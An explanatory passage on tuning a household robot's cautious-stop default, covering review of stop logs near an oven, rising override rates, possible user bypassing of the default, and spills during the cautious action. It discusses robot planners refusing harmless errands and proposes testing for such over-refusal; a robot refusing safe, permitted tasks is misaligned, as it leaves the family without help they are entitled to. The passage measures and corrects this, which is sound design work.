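A robot's records can show that its default needs adjusting. Suppose 12 of its 20 stops in a week happen beside the oven. The glass door may be reflecting the robot's own legs, or the corner may hide a child until the last moment. Someone has to look at the images before changing anything, because a reflection requires better perception, while a blind corner requires a slower approach or a different route. Switching off the trigger in that spot would remove the protection where the family may need it most.

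A rise in overrides is hard to interpret. If a family overruled two in ten activations of the default in March and seven in ten in June, the trigger may have become less accurate, or the family may have stopped checking the floor before answering. Reviewing a random sample of the overruled activations should show which happened. A sudden drop in activations also needs checking, because annoyed users may have found a way to bypass the default.

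To find out whether the robot refuses safe tasks, the manufacturer can include harmless errands in each software test, such as carrying a cold, empty pot to the sink. If the robot completes all of 60 such errands, it probably refuses fewer than 5% of similar errands. Current planners restrict many safe tasks, so this check is worth repeating after every planner update.

Every incident report should state whether the robot was working normally or already carrying out the cautious action. If three of the four spills under the loose trigger happened while the robot was putting the pot down, a stricter trigger could easily cause more spills, because the robot would put the pot down more often. In that case, the designers should leave the threshold alone and improve how the robot puts the pot down, for example by having it brake more gently or choose a surface it can reach without turning round.
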